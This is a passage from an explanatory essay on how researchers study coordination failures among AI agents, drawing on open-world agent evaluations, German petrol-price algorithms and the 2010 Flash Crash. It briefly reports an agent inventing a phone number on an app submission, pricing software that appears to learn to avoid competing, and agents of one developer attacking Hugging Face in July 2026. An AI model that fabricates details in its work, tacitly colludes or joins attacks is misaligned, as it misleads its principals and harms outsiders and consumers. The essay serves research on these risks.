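- **Safety:** researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without releasing it.
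- **Reproducibility:** other researchers can compare methods under the same conditions.

Meeting all five at once is hard. The foundation mentions the tension between scale and fidelity, since thousands of frontier agents are expensive to run. It suggests, among other things, replacing them with smaller models trained to imitate them. Researchers would have to check such replacements carefully. In the cat-and-dog game, a small Qwen model was more cautious than a far larger one, so simulating with the small model would have made coordination look safer than it was. A small model trained to copy the large one might do better, but it could still differ from it in the rare situations that matter most.

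External validity also differs from the other requirements because researchers can only establish it outside the test environment, by comparing predictions from the test with what agents do in actual use.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose to reduce the gap with what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent works on a long and messy task, usually in a real setting. Researchers run only one or a few such tasks. They may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are studying, and they read the record of its actions closely instead of relying on a score.

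In their App Store test, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a simple breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The test cost about $1,000, including $25 to build and submit the app. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of where to find its login details. The agent also invented a phone number, which a benchmark that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app would have missed.

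A similar test with agents from several companies could record how real negotiations break down, including causes that no game designer would have thought of. It would be good evidence that a failure is possible outside the laboratory, but very poor evidence of how likely one is. By the same reasoning as for rare events, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5 per cent, and one negotiation without a failure is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a few runs can't reliably rank models either, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than the results of two agents differ from each other.

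The method has further problems when applied to groups. A person who restarts a crashed program for a single agent building an app is unlikely to change the answer to the research question, but a person who passes on a lost message between two negotiating agents may prevent the failure that the researchers want to observe.

The records are also long, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a record can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, which would take one person about 5,000 hours to read. AI systems can search the records but may miss things, and according to the 2024 proposal, interpreting results is also likely to hold researchers back. Kapoor and colleagues published their full records so that others can look for what they missed. Companies whose agents negotiate with one another may be less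 willing to publish theirs, since the records would reveal what each side was prepared to accept.

### How petrol stations revealed an interaction

Economists have found a way to detect interactions between automated systems without running an experiment. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, which began to use AI-based pricing software on a large scale in 2017. The software learns from past prices and sales and can change a station's prices without human help.

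If stations with the software earn more per litre, that alone doesn't show that the programs affect one another. A program could raise profits simply by predicting demand better. Assad and colleagues therefore compared stations that had competitors nearby with stations that had none. Better prediction should help both, whereas weaker competition can only help a station that has competitors. Among areas with two stations, they also compared those where neither, one or both used the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) give these results in an earlier draft of the paper:

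| Stations in the area | Stations using the software | Change in margin over the wholesale price |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | None that was statistically significant |
| Two | One | None |
| Two | Two | Up 2.2 cents a litre, or about 28% |

If the two programs had independent effects, the change with both in use would be the sum of the changes each produces alone. That sum is about zero, so nearly all of the increase comes from the combination. Laboratory researchers reason the same way when they compare a group's result with what its members achieve separately.

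The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarised a later version of the study in which margins rose by almost 40 per cent in areas with two or three stations that all used the software. A Marketing Science Institute (2024) announcement of a talk by Ershov gives 30 per cent for the same kind of area. In the published study, too, margins rose in such areas only if every station adopted the software.

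Part of the uncertainty arises because nobody outside the companies knew which stations had the software, so the researchers had to infer it from sudden changes in behaviour. In the later version, they looked at how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, compared with about 30 per cent under a different test in the 2020 draft.

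Stations also didn't adopt the software at random. A well-managed station may be more likely both to buy it and to raise its profits for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of whether its head office supported the software, which shouldn't depend on how good one station's manager is. When they used the quality of local broadband instead, the results had the same direction but were about five times larger. Any other cause of the higher margins would have to work only where all the competing stations had switched.

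The timing suggests that the programs learned to avoid competing. In the 2020 draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in an area had adopted the software, so a laboratory study that simulated only the first six months would have missed the increase. Clark and Ershov add that where all stations used the software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which makes cutting prices pointless.

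This is a case of possible collusion, in which the stations gain and drivers pay more, though Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of illegal conduct. Researchers could use the same design to look for coordination failures. Suppose companies start using AI agents to negotiate purchases, some earlier than others. Talks collapse in 5 per cent of cases when people negotiate for both sides, 5 per cent when one side uses an agent, and 15 per cent when both do. The extra 10 percentage points would come from agents negotiating with each other.

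The researchers would still have to show that both companies would have preferred a deal, since some talks ought to collapse. That would require knowing the worst terms each side would have accepted and checking that neither agent had simply made a mistake. German petrol stations were unusually easy to study because the law requires them to disclose their prices, whereas companies don't have to disclose how their negotiations went.

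### The Flash Crash

Even complete records may not settle what caused a failure. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value.

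The crash began in the market for E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' account of the sequence:

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | Buyers' remaining orders are below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange halts trading in the contracts for five seconds |
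| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 p.m. | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 3:08 p.m. | The contracts are nearly back at their earlier price |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They then began to pass the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect (reprinted in Mother Jones, 2010).

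This trading made the market look busier than it was. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders raised the volume to 100,000 by trading with one another, the program would try to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had arrived. On this account, neither the fund's program nor the fast traders' programs alone would have caused such a fall.

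Others have explained the crash differently. In an early draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. The published version emphasises that these traders behaved the same way during the crash as on the three days before, whereas the slower market makers changed their behaviour. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 on sale. This fits a theory in which a large enough sale can cause a crash without any bad news, because the traders who would normally buy can't take on so much risk.

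Kirilenko and colleagues also list several rival findings. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never placed orders to sell immediately at the best available price. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were of this kind, and suggested that the usual link between the contracts and an equivalent investment fund had broken down. Easley and colleagues found signs that those offering to trade faced unusual risk in the hours before the crash.

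These disagreements affect whether the crash counts as a multipolar coordination failure. Different owners controlled the programs, and most owners would probably have preferred an orderly market, although some traders may have profited. But if the fund's program caused the crash, a rule to stop selling when the price fell too far would have prevented it. That rule would also have served the fund better, so the crash would fail the third condition. If instead the market was so fragile that any large sale could have set off a crash, repairing one program would only have postponed the problem.

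Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before it, with the accounts on both sides. Few researchers will have such good data on an incident between AI agents. But the records could not show what would have happened if the fund had sold more slowly and everything else had stayed the same. A laboratory can provide that kind of comparison, so simulations remain useful even when they are unrealistic. Researchers could simulate a market with and without the program's volume rule, then check whether the simulated crash follows the pattern in the records.

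Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed after the five-second halt, and no one had to identify or repair the program at fault. One case isn't enough to prove that the halt ended the crash, but exchanges can test halt rules far more easily than they can test every combination of traders.

### Evidence from AI agents in use

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules, and there is much less evidence about agents built on language models. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. They belonged to one developer and cooperated where they should not have, so the attack was not a coordination failure in the sense used here. It did show that a test of AI agents can harm outsiders.

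The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by experts from many countries, found that evidence from deployed systems "remains limited". In a call for proposals issued after May 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation described a lack of realistic and reproducible test environments as the bottleneck in research on agents that serve different principals. It asked for methods of using data from real deployments to build such environments and check their results.

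Some of the missing data would not be hard to collect. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use, so that researchers can tell whether margins rise because competitors use the same program or because they use different ones. A similar census of the agents that companies use to buy, sell and negotiate would let researchers repeat the petrol study's comparison without guessing which companies had adopted agents.
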